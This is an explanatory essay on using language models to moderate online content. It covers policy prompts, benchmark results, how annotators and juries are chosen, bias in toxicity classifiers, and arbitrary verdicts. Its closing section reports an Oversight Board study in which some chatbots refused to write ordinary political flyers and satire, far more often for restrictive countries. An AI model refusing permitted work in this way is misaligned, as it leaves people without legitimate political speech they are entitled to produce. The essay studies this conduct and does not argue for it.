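Under this exception, the caption is still easy to fake, and a woman too upset to write one has to wait for a reviewer. A rule about purpose would handle both cases better if anyone could apply it reliably. Palla and colleagues worry that policy writers will too readily choose rules that suit the model over rules that suit the problem. The pressure to write rules that are easy to apply is older than LLMs, though. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, large platforms already write near black-and-white codes for their frontline reviewers and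 mostly forbid them to use discretion.

The draft also doesn't cover the sender's name, which is visible in the screenshot. If the platform has another rule against exposing private individuals, the post may pass one rule and break the other, so the prompt has to specify which takes precedence. However, OpenAI found that adding policies to a prompt slightly reduces accuracy. In its early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or word fragments, worked best, although the model can handle about 10,000. Meta's policy, by comparison, is 26,298 words long, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026). Somebody has to split or condense a document of that size, and a condensed rule may no longer cover the same posts.

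### What gpt-oss-safeguard can do

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for this kind of work. Anyone can download the model, which comes in two sizes (120b and 20b). It takes a policy and the content to judge, then outputs a verdict and its reasoning. That reasoning may not be what produced the verdict, and OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that it can contain invented material that does not match the policy. The model is a public counterpart to Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

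In OpenAI's main test, the model receives several policies at once, and a case counts as correct only if the model gives the right verdict under every policy. The larger version got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one 43.6%. The company's general-purpose model of the time, gpt-5-thinking, got 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. The model that OpenAI trained further to make the larger version got only 32.5%, so the extra training helped a good deal.

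The 46.3% score counts only the cases in which the model judged every policy correctly, so it can be much lower than the model's accuracy on a single policy. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would get all ten right in about 46% of cases (0.926¹⁰). With five policies, an accuracy of about 86% on each would give the same result. OpenAI does not state the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single policy can't be calculated from the score. Errors probably also cluster on the same difficult posts, which would make the accuracy on each policy lower than these calculations suggest.

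The scoring is harsh, but it resembles the woman's situation. Her post has to pass the rules on hate speech, bullying and privacy, and one wrong decision is enough to get it removed.

gpt-oss-safeguard's lead over gpt-5-thinking is only three points, and it disappears on ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot. Performance on ToxicChat is usually measured by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that break the rule) with recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags). gpt-5-thinking scored 81.0%, and the two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 79.3% and 79.9%. The main attraction of gpt-oss-safeguard was that its performance came close to that of a much larger model.

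OpenAI states two limits of the model. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, especially on complex risks, and it is too slow and expensive to run easily on all of a platform's content. OpenAI handles the second limit by using small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and passing only that to Safety Reasoner. On a social platform, this would save money but miss more veiled attacks, because a post like the Polish one about curtains that hang themselves might never reach the model that could decode it.

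### Newer models and real posts

A model can do well on many tests by applying the common notion of hate speech instead of reading the rule closely. Such a model would ignore clause 3. Chakrabarti and colleagues tried to prevent this by training CoPE on rules that contradict one another. The same post appears once with a strict policy and the label "violates", and again with a permissive policy and the opposite label. The model cannot get both labels right from a general sense of what is offensive, so it has to use the policy's text. *AdaGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to records of what AI agents have done, keeping the record the same and changing only a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the rule.

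*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) turns each rule into a yes-or-no question. It trains a model, also called Shieldstral, on texts, each paired with a question that fits and a closely related one that does not. The model is much smaller than gpt-oss-safeguard and answers with a single word instead of a long chain of reasoning. On a test of categories that differ from those in its training, it reached an F1 score of 91.3%, against 94.1% for the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. These figures are not comparable with the 46.3% above, because the models answered one short question at a time about texts that LLMs had written for the test.

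Real posts are harder to classify. Majumdar and colleagues collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, labelled them by hand and gave various models Bluesky's policy to apply. The researchers judged 2.7% of 1,000 randomly chosen posts to be unsafe, but Shieldstral flagged 34% of them, perhaps because it was trained on short questions, which are very different from a long policy.

The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 score of 0.60, against 0.22 for the system Bluesky used. Gemini found about 18 of the 27 unsafe posts and wrongly flagged about 15 others, while Bluesky's system found about three and flagged none wrongly. A platform that switched to Gemini would catch far more abuse but would also start flagging innocent posts. Twenty-seven unsafe posts is a small sample for ranking models, and researchers rather than professional moderators assigned the reference labels.

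The study gives better evidence on how much detail a rule needs. When the prompt contained only short definitions of the labels, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding the detailed criteria and exceptions roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 scores by up to 25%. The detailed policy was about 3,000 words long, well above the length OpenAI's guide recommends, so for newer models brevity may matter less than a clear account of what the platform allows.

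The researchers also replaced the detailed rules in the prompt with ten of Bluesky's past decisions for each label. Gemini did almost as well as before, with an F1 score of 0.59, but cost 2.7 times as much to run. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, became about 6.5 times slower. Typical examples of each violation worked best. When the researchers instead chose the past violations most similar to the post under review, the models flagged too many posts.

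### The same rule in different words

Two versions of a rule can mean the same to a person and still produce different verdicts. Palla and colleagues tested this with 2,115 requests that users of a music platform had typed to create playlists. They rewrote the policy in several styles and gave each version to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. A version with altered punctuation and a concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but led to different verdicts on some requests. The most accurate version used headings and bullet points, and the wordiest was the least accurate.

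Larger models were less sensitive to wording, but still affected by it. In one comparison, a plain version written for human annotators was about five points more accurate on hate than the structured version, although their average accuracy hardly differed. A platform that checks only the average would see no reason to prefer either version, even though the choice might determine whether the woman's post stays up.

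Models have improved since then. Majumdar and colleagues found that 95–96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same when they changed how much of Bluesky's policy they gave it. But most posts are easy to judge, and the few verdicts that changed probably include many of the disputed ones.

Changing the model can affect decisions as much as changing the policy's wording. Under the same policy, Gemma 4 sometimes classified a post as rude when Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 classified it as safe. When the researchers asked for the relevant passages, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. The woman's post presents the same choice between clause 1 and clause 3. Neither model was plainly mistaken, since the two researchers who reviewed these disagreements agreed on the better decision in only 40% of them.

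Chakrabarti and colleagues use this sensitivity to draft clearer rules. They ask an LLM to reword a rule without changing its meaning, then apply both versions to the same posts. People review only the posts on which the verdicts differ, since a mismatch often points to an ambiguity. They revise the rule and repeat the process until the two versions agree closely, with an F1 score above 0.9.

Clause 3 would probably fail its first round. It covers a poster whose words "report having received" the message. If a friend shares the woman's screenshot with the caption "She got this last night", one version of the clause might cover the friend and another might not. The platform would have to decide whether friends may share such screenshots, a question its staff may not have considered. Staff can't use the method to answer that question, or to catch a bad verdict that both versions produce.

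### Judging by past cases

In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a platform adds exceptions to a rule already in use. Most of them work at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. They took 50,000 of its posts on relations between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between the sexes. They then added four exceptions, including one for factual remarks about a particular person that do not generalise to all men or all women. The exceptions changed the correct label of 10,000 posts.

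An LLM with the policy in its prompt did badly, with an average precision of about 50% before the change and 46% after it. Average precision fell from 77% to 65% for a model that the researchers had trained on labelled posts, but only from 85% to 83% for their own system, CaseLaw.

CaseLaw stores up to 40,000 past cases, each with a label and a reason, instead of a written rule. For a new post, it finds the 16 most similar cases and counts each one that is similar enough as a vote for that case's label. If none is similar enough, the post goes to a person. Moderators change the policy by relabeling the affected cases, without changing the models. This relabeling accounts for part of CaseLaw's advantage over the prompted LLM, because it gave CaseLaw people's new verdicts on the affected cases, while the LLM had only the policy text.

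Such a library works like precedent in a court. The platform could show the woman the earlier case that decided hers, which is more concrete than a clause number. But she could not read 40,000 cases before posting to learn what the platform allows. Two screenshots that differ only in their captions may also look very similar to the system. As Palla and colleagues suggest, a platform can use both methods, with a written rule for everyone to read and a smaller collection of difficult cases for testing it.

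### Who can read and change the rule

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a prompt cannot govern a community, however well written. Their technical objection is that the company that built the model may have given it instructions that override the platform's rules when the two conflict. This is a serious problem for a platform that rents a model. A platform that runs an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard on its own computers controls all the written instructions, but not what the model learned in training.

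The objection about people is harder to answer. On Reddit and similar sites, volunteers write the rules, argue about borderline posts and adjust the rules as the community changes. If a model takes over the daily decisions, Neumann and colleagues expect the volunteers to lose the knowledge they need to revise the rules well. The volunteers may also keep the prompt secret so that nobody can work around it, which would hide the rule from other members. The loss would be smaller on Facebook, where most reviewers never had a say in the rules.

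Neumann and colleagues conclude that LLMs should only assist human decisions, because a model cannot take responsibility for what it does. But the people who adopt a rule can answer for it even when software applies it, as they do with a bank of known images. It is harder to find the right person after a mistake. Palla and colleagues point out that a bad verdict may come from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation or both, so the policy writer, the prompt engineer and the model's supplier can all blame one another. Finding that person becomes harder still if a machine drafts the rule. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, built a system that searches the web and writes a full moderation policy from a short human description. In several areas, its policies worked about as well as sections written by experts. Somebody at the platform would still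 have to adopt such a policy and be able to defend it.

Despite these drawbacks, a prompt is much quicker to change than a classifier. Suppose users complain on a Monday that the platform keeps removing screenshots of abuse. Fixing a classifier would require relabelling and retraining, but policy staff can add clause 3 to a prompt that afternoon, test the new version overnight on posts that people have already labelled, and put it into service on Tuesday. If the platform publishes the prompt, users can point out a missing clause and propose one. A day is enough only for a small repair, because writing and testing a new policy takes much longer than editing the text, as Neumann and colleagues note.

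The platform can delete clause 3 just as quickly, without changing its public rules. Palla and colleagues propose a log that records each change to a prompt and the reason for it. They intend it mainly for auditors, but it would also help users. With a public, dated log, the woman could find out whether the exception was in force on the night she posted.

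## Choosing whose judgements count as correct

Before the platform starts using clause 3, it tests the prompt on posts that people have already labelled. If the model's verdicts match 95% of the labels, the platform will call the model 95% accurate. That figure measures agreement with the people who supplied the labels, and other people might have labelled the same posts differently. Choosing annotators is a moral decision as well as a recruitment one, because it determines which verdicts count as mistakes, but companies tend to treat it only as recruitment.

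### Ten people and one message

Suppose the man who abused the woman also posted his message publicly, and the platform asks ten people whether it is abusive. Three of them belong to the group the slur insults, and they say it is. The other seven think it is a crude joke and say it isn't. The majority vote makes "not abusive" the correct label, so the message stays up, and a model that removed it would be scored as making an error.

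The platform then convenes a jury of ten, with six members of the insulted group and four other people. If everyone votes as their counterparts did before, the jury finds the message abusive by six votes to four and the platform removes it. The message, the rule and people's opinions are the same as before.

The effect of allocating seats depends on how far the groups' judgements differ. Suppose a share *p* of the group's members and a share *q* of everyone else would call a message abusive. If the group holds a share *s* of the seats, the expected share of votes for removal is *sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*. In the example, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the group needs more than half the seats to get the message removed. If *p* were 0.7 and *q* 0.4, it would need more than a third. If *p* and *q* were both above one half, or both below it, no allocation of seats would change the expected verdict.

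A majority label also does not record how close the vote was. A post that seven out of ten people accept gets the same label as one that all ten accept, so a classifier trained on such labels cannot learn which posts people disagree about.

### Perspective and its anonymous annotators

Much of the early evidence on this problem came from studies of Perspective, Jigsaw's tool for scoring toxicity, and of similar classifiers. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective, launched in 2017, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times and other publishers built it into their comment systems.

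Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its instructions to annotators were looser, and let them apply the label if a comment was rude or might drive people away. Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were. In its own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and Jigsaw published this failure, which few companies would have done. But outsiders could not tell whether such errors came from the annotators, their instructions or the comments they labelled.

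*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) showed that dialect could produce the same kind of error. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95%. The paper also found that, in two large collections of tweets, crowdworkers were more likely to label a tweet "offensive" or "abusive" if it had more signs of African American English.

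Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. Even by the crowdworkers' own labels, one of them wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9% of those in English that the researchers classed as white-aligned. On a separate set of tweets, the classifiers flagged African American English more than twice as often as white-aligned English. Software had inferred the dialect from the words, an imperfect method, but one of the classifiers was also 1.5 times as likely to flag tweets by people who had identified themselves as African American.

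In an experiment, the researchers also asked annotators whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the experiment shows that a label depends on what annotators know about the speaker as well as on who the annotators are. Similarly, an annotator who sees the slur in the woman's screenshot without her caption may label it differently from one who sees both.

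Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will offer no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The judgements of Perspective's annotators will still affect language models, because AI developers used Perspective to decide which text to remove from training data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this filtering removed a disproportionate amount of African American English and LGBTQ writing, and that researchers then used Perspective to grade the finished models. A model that shared Perspective's errors would therefore have scored well.

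Newer tools that take a written policy as input still need labelled posts for testing, and having an LLM label them doesn't avoid the choice of whose judgement counts. *Rating the Raters* (2026) reports that LLMs apply a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful when it targets some groups than when it targets others.

### Seating a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to choose annotators openly. The system needs a dataset that records who gave each label and some facts about that person. The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 annotators had also stated their race, gender, politics and other characteristics. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", two annotators of the same comment disagreed 36% of the time.

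The system first learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment that nobody has rated yet. It works like a film recommendation service, combining the text of the comment with the person's past ratings and the ratings of similar people. The platform then specifies the jury, for example twelve seats with half for women and a third for Black jurors. The system draws real annotators from the dataset who fit the seats and predicts each one's rating. For a jury *J* of twelve, the verdict on comment *x* is the average of those predictions:

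*v*(*x*) = (1/12) Σ *ŷ*ⱼ(*x*), summed over the jurors *j* in *J*.

One draw might seat unusual people, so the system draws 100 juries to the same specification and takes the median of their verdicts. In the researchers' test, a comment counted as toxic if the median was 1 ("slightly toxic") or more. The system can also find the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict. For the man's message, it would report that moving two seats from the insulted group to other people turns a 6–4 vote for removal into a 6–4 vote against it. The moderator can then see that the verdict depends heavily on the make-up of the jury.

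The jury system predicted individuals' ratings much more accurately than an ordinary classifier trained on combined labels. On the scale from 0 to 4, its average error was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for the classifier. The classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. The jury system nearly closed that gap, with errors of 0.65 and 0.62 respectively.

Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose juries, and analysed sixteen of those juries. The moderators gave non-white people a share of seats 2.9 times their share of the original dataset, which was 74% white. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the annotators more than usual. The researchers did not compare these juries with one that had the dataset's original make-up, so some of the reversals may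 come from the better prediction method rather than the choice of jurors.

### Do people vote as groups?

In the worked example, every member of the insulted group votes one way and everyone else votes the other. Real people don't divide so neatly, and a group's average can be a poor guide to any one member's judgement. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring things about individuals from group averages the ecological fallacy.

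Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using annotators from the same dataset. They started with a model that learned each person's labelling habits separately, then added information about gender, age, education or sexual orientation. This did not significantly improve the predictions, and assigning people to groups at random worked about as well as using their real groups.

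Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with an LLM in a later experiment, *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 on 2,614 people's ratings of qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education seemed to help, but the gains came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique, so the model was using the description to identify individuals. The description added almost nothing for people the model had never seen. A platform therefore can't create a credible Black or female juror by telling an LLM to answer as one.

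Gordon and colleagues anticipated this objection, so their system predicts individuals' judgements and shows how widely members of a group differ. When they removed the individual information and kept only the groups, the average error rose from 0.61 to 0.81. This fits well with Orlikowski's results. A person's past labels are informative, and once a model has them, knowing the person's group adds little.

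That answers the worry about prediction but doesn't explain why a group should have reserved seats when its members can disagree a great deal. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQ and female annotators about tweets containing slurs that some members of their own group have reclaimed. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement within the groups ranged from 0.06 to 0.21. Only 21 people completed the task, and they often had to guess who had written the tweet, but the results give little reason to think that three members can speak for a group.

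Raters' beliefs may affect their judgements more than their identity does. In *Annotators with Attitudes* by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), 641 people rated fifteen posts. Black participants found the anti-Black posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did. Racial attitudes, measured by a questionnaire, predicted the ratings much better, with people who held more racist beliefs rating those posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.51). A platform that used such a questionnaire to select jurors would be choosing the verdict in advance.

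Other evidence shows that groups do differ, especially when a post is about one of them. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links sharply divided toxicity labels to annotators' ethnicity and gender across several datasets. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had members of the targeted group and outsiders label 6,822 posts. They disagreed on 27.5% of them. Outsiders more often called a post toxic, the reverse of the worked example. With posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Giving a group extra seats can therefore decrease or increase the number of posts removed.

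The best argument for reserving jury seats for members of the affected group is that they know how the word is used and have to live with the result. Both reasons hold even if members disagree with each other, so a platform that accepts this argument should seat enough of them to show their disagreements. It should reserve seats only on juries that judge posts concerning the group, and not on those that judge bulk spam, for example.

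### Estimating who is reliable

Another method treats disagreement as information about the annotators. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) applied it to more than 250,000 labels that nearly 700 people had given to tweets, Reddit comments and news. The labels record whether a text expresses a moral concern such as care or fairness, not whether it is abusive.

The method is Bayesian, meaning that it calculates how probable each possible answer is in light of the labels. It assumes that each text has a true category *z* and that each annotator *j* makes errors at some rate. If the annotators give labels *y*ⱼ, then

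Pr(*z* = *k*) ∝ π*ₖ* ∏ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ⱼ).

Here π*ₖ* is how common category *k* is, and θⱼ(*k*, *y*ⱼ) is the chance that annotator *j* gives the label *y*ⱼ to a text whose true category is *k*. The calculation estimates the true categories and the error rates together.

The formula can support either verdict on the man's message. Suppose that "abusive" and "not abusive" start out equally likely. If all ten annotators are right 70% of the time, three votes for "abusive" against seven mean the message has about a 3% chance of being abusive. If the three members of the insulted group are right 95% of the time and the others only 60%, the chance is over 99%.

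The method estimates each annotator's reliability from the labels themselves, mostly from how well people's answers agree. A minority that regularly sees abuse where most annotators see none will therefore tend to look unreliable. That is sensible if the minority is careless, but in a dispute about values it favours the majority much as a vote would, only less visibly. The method uses disagreement to find one right answer, whereas a jury can report a split without resolving it.

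Skorski and Landowska found that Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. On average, the models missed 19% of the moral content while people missed 53%, though the models raised somewhat more false alarms. However, the researchers counted each model as one more annotator when they estimated the true answers. Because each text had only about two and a half human labels, a model's label could noticeably influence the answers it was graded against.

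### A community's own labels

A platform can also let each community set its own standard. On many forums, members' votes on comments already provide a rough label of what the community values. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise these values, using 75,000 comments from fifteen sections of Reddit. For each section, it counted comments scoring in the top 5% as valued and compared them with comments from the bottom 70%.

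Each model's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen valued comment above a randomly chosen one from the other set, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o had the best result from prompting, 0.62, when its prompt included the comment being replied to and a description of the community. ModernBERT, a small model trained on labelled comments from each community, scored 0.74. With plain prompts, the LLMs missed more than 80% of the comments that members valued. They marked down swearing, short jokes and references that only regulars would understand. Ranking the least toxic comments highest scored 0.45, worse than guessing.

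GPT-4o is an old model now, and newer ones may do better. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and upvotes partly depend on how early or visible a comment is. The study also concerns what members like, and a comment that nobody upvotes may still be acceptable. Even so, the study gives platforms good reason to test a model on a community's own examples before assuming that a description of the community is enough.

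Training a separate model for each community helped only a little. A single ModernBERT trained on all fifteen communities scored 0.73, almost as high as the separate models. Most of the advantage over prompting seems to have come from training on real votes, which a platform could do without building a model for every forum.

Community labels have the same weakness as any majority vote, on a smaller scale. If the man posts his message in a forum of like-minded friends, they may vote it to the top, and the woman has no vote because she isn't a member.

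### Choosing between the standards

The remaining option is a panel of experts, such as trained policy staff or specialists in hate speech. Training makes people more consistent. In the datasets that Skorski and Landowska used, trained coders agreed with one another considerably more than crowdworkers did, although the two groups read different texts. But experts may agree because they have had the same training, and they still disagree on contested questions. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages they checked.

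The four standards would treat the man's message differently:

| Whose labels count | Verdict on the message | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority of annotators | Stays up, 7 to 3 | Cheap and simple | Outvotes the people the slur targets |
| A jury with chosen seats | Comes down, 6 to 4 | Shows whose views decided | Whoever chooses the seats can steer the verdict |
| An expert panel | Depends on the written rule | Consistent, and can give reasons | May not know how the word is used, and nobody elected it |
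| The community where he posted it | Depends on the forum | Fits local humour and customs | Can approve abuse of outsiders |

A platform can use different standards for different kinds of judgement. Experts are well suited to labelling posts when the rule is clear but hard to apply consistently. A jury makes more sense when the answer depends on how a word strikes the people it describes. Communities can set a stricter tone for their own discussions, as long as their votes can't override the platform's protection against abuse.

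For all of these, the platform should keep each person's label as well as the result. Hartmann and colleagues want tools to report how far people agree and to document disagreements between groups instead of averaging them out. A six-to-four split would then mark the man's message as a case for a human reviewer, which a bare "abusive" label would not. If records this detailed leak, however, they can expose an annotator's race, politics or sexual orientation.

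Somebody also has to choose the jury, and Gordon and colleagues warn that a company could pick a biased one or use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They want companies to publish the make-up of their juries and let outsiders try different ones. The man could then complain that the platform had stacked the jury against him, and the platform would have to explain why the insulted group held six of the ten seats.

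## Testing a model for values nobody chose

A platform can publish its rule and the make-up of its jury, but the model that applies the rule applies other standards too, none of them chosen by the people who wrote the rule. An LLM's developer first trains it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then adjusts it using ratings of its answers, and often adds instructions and filters. All of this affects what the model treats as offensive, dangerous or normal. The developer chose some of these standards deliberately, while others came from the text or from raters, whose leanings affect a model much as labellers' leanings affect a classifier.

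### How training text becomes a standard

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced one such standard to its source. They gathered about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected, and searched for long passages from them in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. They found matches in 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

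The researchers then gave Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, extra training on such articles. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave answers in Chinese that were, almost 80% of the time, more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Llama 2's original training included little Chinese, so the same number of articles would probably change a large commercial model much less.

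Waight and colleagues also questioned commercial models in the main languages of 37 countries. The less free a country's press, the more favourably the models described its government in its own language. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the experiment's results. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence chatbots.

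A model that praises a president when asked about him might still correctly leave up a post that insults him. The platform therefore has to test the model's moderation decisions separately from its answers about governments.

### Changing one feature at a time

A platform can find a model's standards by giving it two posts that differ in only one respect. Suppose the man's abusive message insults one religious group, and the platform makes a copy that names another group instead. If the model consistently removes one version and leaves the other up, the group's name caused the different decisions.

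Fasching and Lelkes did this in *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) with more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each hateful sentence began with "All" or "Some", followed by one of 125 group names and a hostile phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most ended with an incitement, ranging from a vague call for action to a call for violence. Combining the parts in every possible way produced 958,500 hateful sentences, with the same 7,668 for each group except for the name. The remaining sentences were positive or neutral. The groups included races and religions but also graduate students, anti-vaxxers and "woke people", and some of the names were slurs.

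Seven systems scored the sentences from 0 to 1. They were the moderation tools of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, four general LLMs (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Jigsaw's Perspective. For the same hateful text about "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's tool to 0.943 with Mistral's. The systems disagreed substantially about most groups. For 98 of the 125, the standard deviation of their average scores was above 0.2.

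Scores varied less for race, gender and sexual orientation (standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.23) than for class, education and interest groups (around 0.3). Laws and platform rules usually protect the first three categories, so the systems may have learned a shared convention. The choice of names probably contributed too. Five of the eight names for groups defined by sexual orientation were slurs, and most systems score slurs near the top of the scale, where there is little room to differ.

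Comparing two groups within each system is more useful to a platform than comparing the systems' averages. For six of the systems, Fasching and Lelkes report figures for both "woke people" and "Christians":

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
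| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Mistral's moderation tool | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |

OpenAI's tool treated the two groups very differently, while Mistral's treated them almost the same. Which result is better depends on the platform's rule. The draft rule with clauses 1 to 4 protects religious groups but not political ones, so a large difference would be appropriate. A platform that promises to protect everyone from dehumanising language would want no difference. A platform that buys either tool without checking how it treats the two groups adopts one of these policies without choosing it.

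Whether a post is removed also depends on the threshold applied to its score. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the data that OpenAI's tool flags a sentence at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so one tool can flag a score that the other would not. The general LLMs had no single cut-off. Mistral Large, for example, flagged sentences about Christians at a lower score than sentences containing slurs for Black people. Platforms can also set their own thresholds. The figures therefore show that the systems treat groups differently, but not how many posts about each group would be removed.

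The positive sentences are closer to the case of the woman with the screenshot, because some of them contain a slur without a hostile statement. Claude scored sentences that called Black people "great" but used a slur for them between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's tool scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Neither is plainly wrong, since such a sentence could be a clumsy compliment or a sneer. But a moderator that scores like Claude is more likely to remove the woman's post because of the word alone, and one that scores like OpenAI's tool is more likely to let through abuse phrased as praise. The tools also disagreed about praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan, which Mistral's scored above 0.99 and OpenAI's scored at 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count the high scores as false positives, but many people would want a platform to flag praise for the Klan.

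The models are old, and the sentences are much cruder than most real abuse. Fasching and Lelkes also gave the models no definition of hate speech, to measure their built-in idea of it. In a pilot with 1,000 sentences, they tried ten prompts, some with definitions, and each model's verdicts barely changed. A short definition may therefore do little to override a model's built-in idea of hate speech. The tests with Bluesky's policy showed that a full policy can do more, though it did not remove the differences between models.

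### Verdicts that depend on chance

Models can also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with values. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained a toxic speech classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions whose accuracy was close to that of a leading public model. In their experiments, changing the seed could reverse the verdict on about 30% of texts.

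The researchers call this share arbitrariness. For *n* texts and a set of equally good models, it is

*A* = (1/*n*) × (the number of texts on which at least two of the models disagree).

This measure counts a text even if only one of the 35 models dissents, so a result of nearly a third does not mean that the models are evenly split on that many texts. A second measure, pairwise disagreement, is the chance that two models picked at random differ on a text. It is about 6% when the models split 34 to 1 and about 51% when they split 18 to 17. Other teams had designed several of the datasets to be difficult, so everyday posts would probably divide the models less.

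Still, the models sometimes disagreed about texts that human annotators had judged unanimously. They gave conflicting verdicts on 38% of statements about race but only 20% of misogynistic or misandrist ones. Gomez and colleagues compare the system to a judge who flips a coin. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because a finished classifier normally gives the same post the same verdict every time. Because of that consistency, the woman cannot discover that an equally accurate version would have left her post up, and the platform won't know either unless it trains several versions.

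One remedy is to train several models, take a majority vote and send close votes to a person, but this costs more. Platforms that use an LLM instead of training a classifier can have the same problem when the supplier replaces the model. The new version may match the old one's accuracy but make different mistakes, so different users lose their posts. Chance can also produce what looks like a bias against a group. The bias harms the group whatever caused it, but if the cause is chance, retraining may pass the disadvantage to another group.

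### What chatbots refuse to write

LLMs also moderate their own output. If a chatbot refuses to write a protest flyer, there may be no flyer for a platform to judge. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined such refusals in ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

The Board picked five jurisdictions that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The targets in each jurisdiction were a high office, a named person, an institution and the government as a whole. The Board sent every model seven requests about each target, five times each. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, and the Board turned off the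 hosting companies' extra safety filters. This produced 13,524 usable responses in March 2026. To tell refusals from answers, the Board used CoPE, the small moderation model that Chakrabarti and colleagues had described, which agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

Two of the seven requests asked for critical political material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones. The other requests showed no such gap. Models declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both sets of jurisdictions and refused more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence.

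The averages hide large differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, and GPT-5.2 refused about as often for one set of jurisdictions as for the other. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests for the permissive jurisdictions and 30% of those for the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59%, respectively. It wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, though some of its refusals cited a rule against criticising any political leader.

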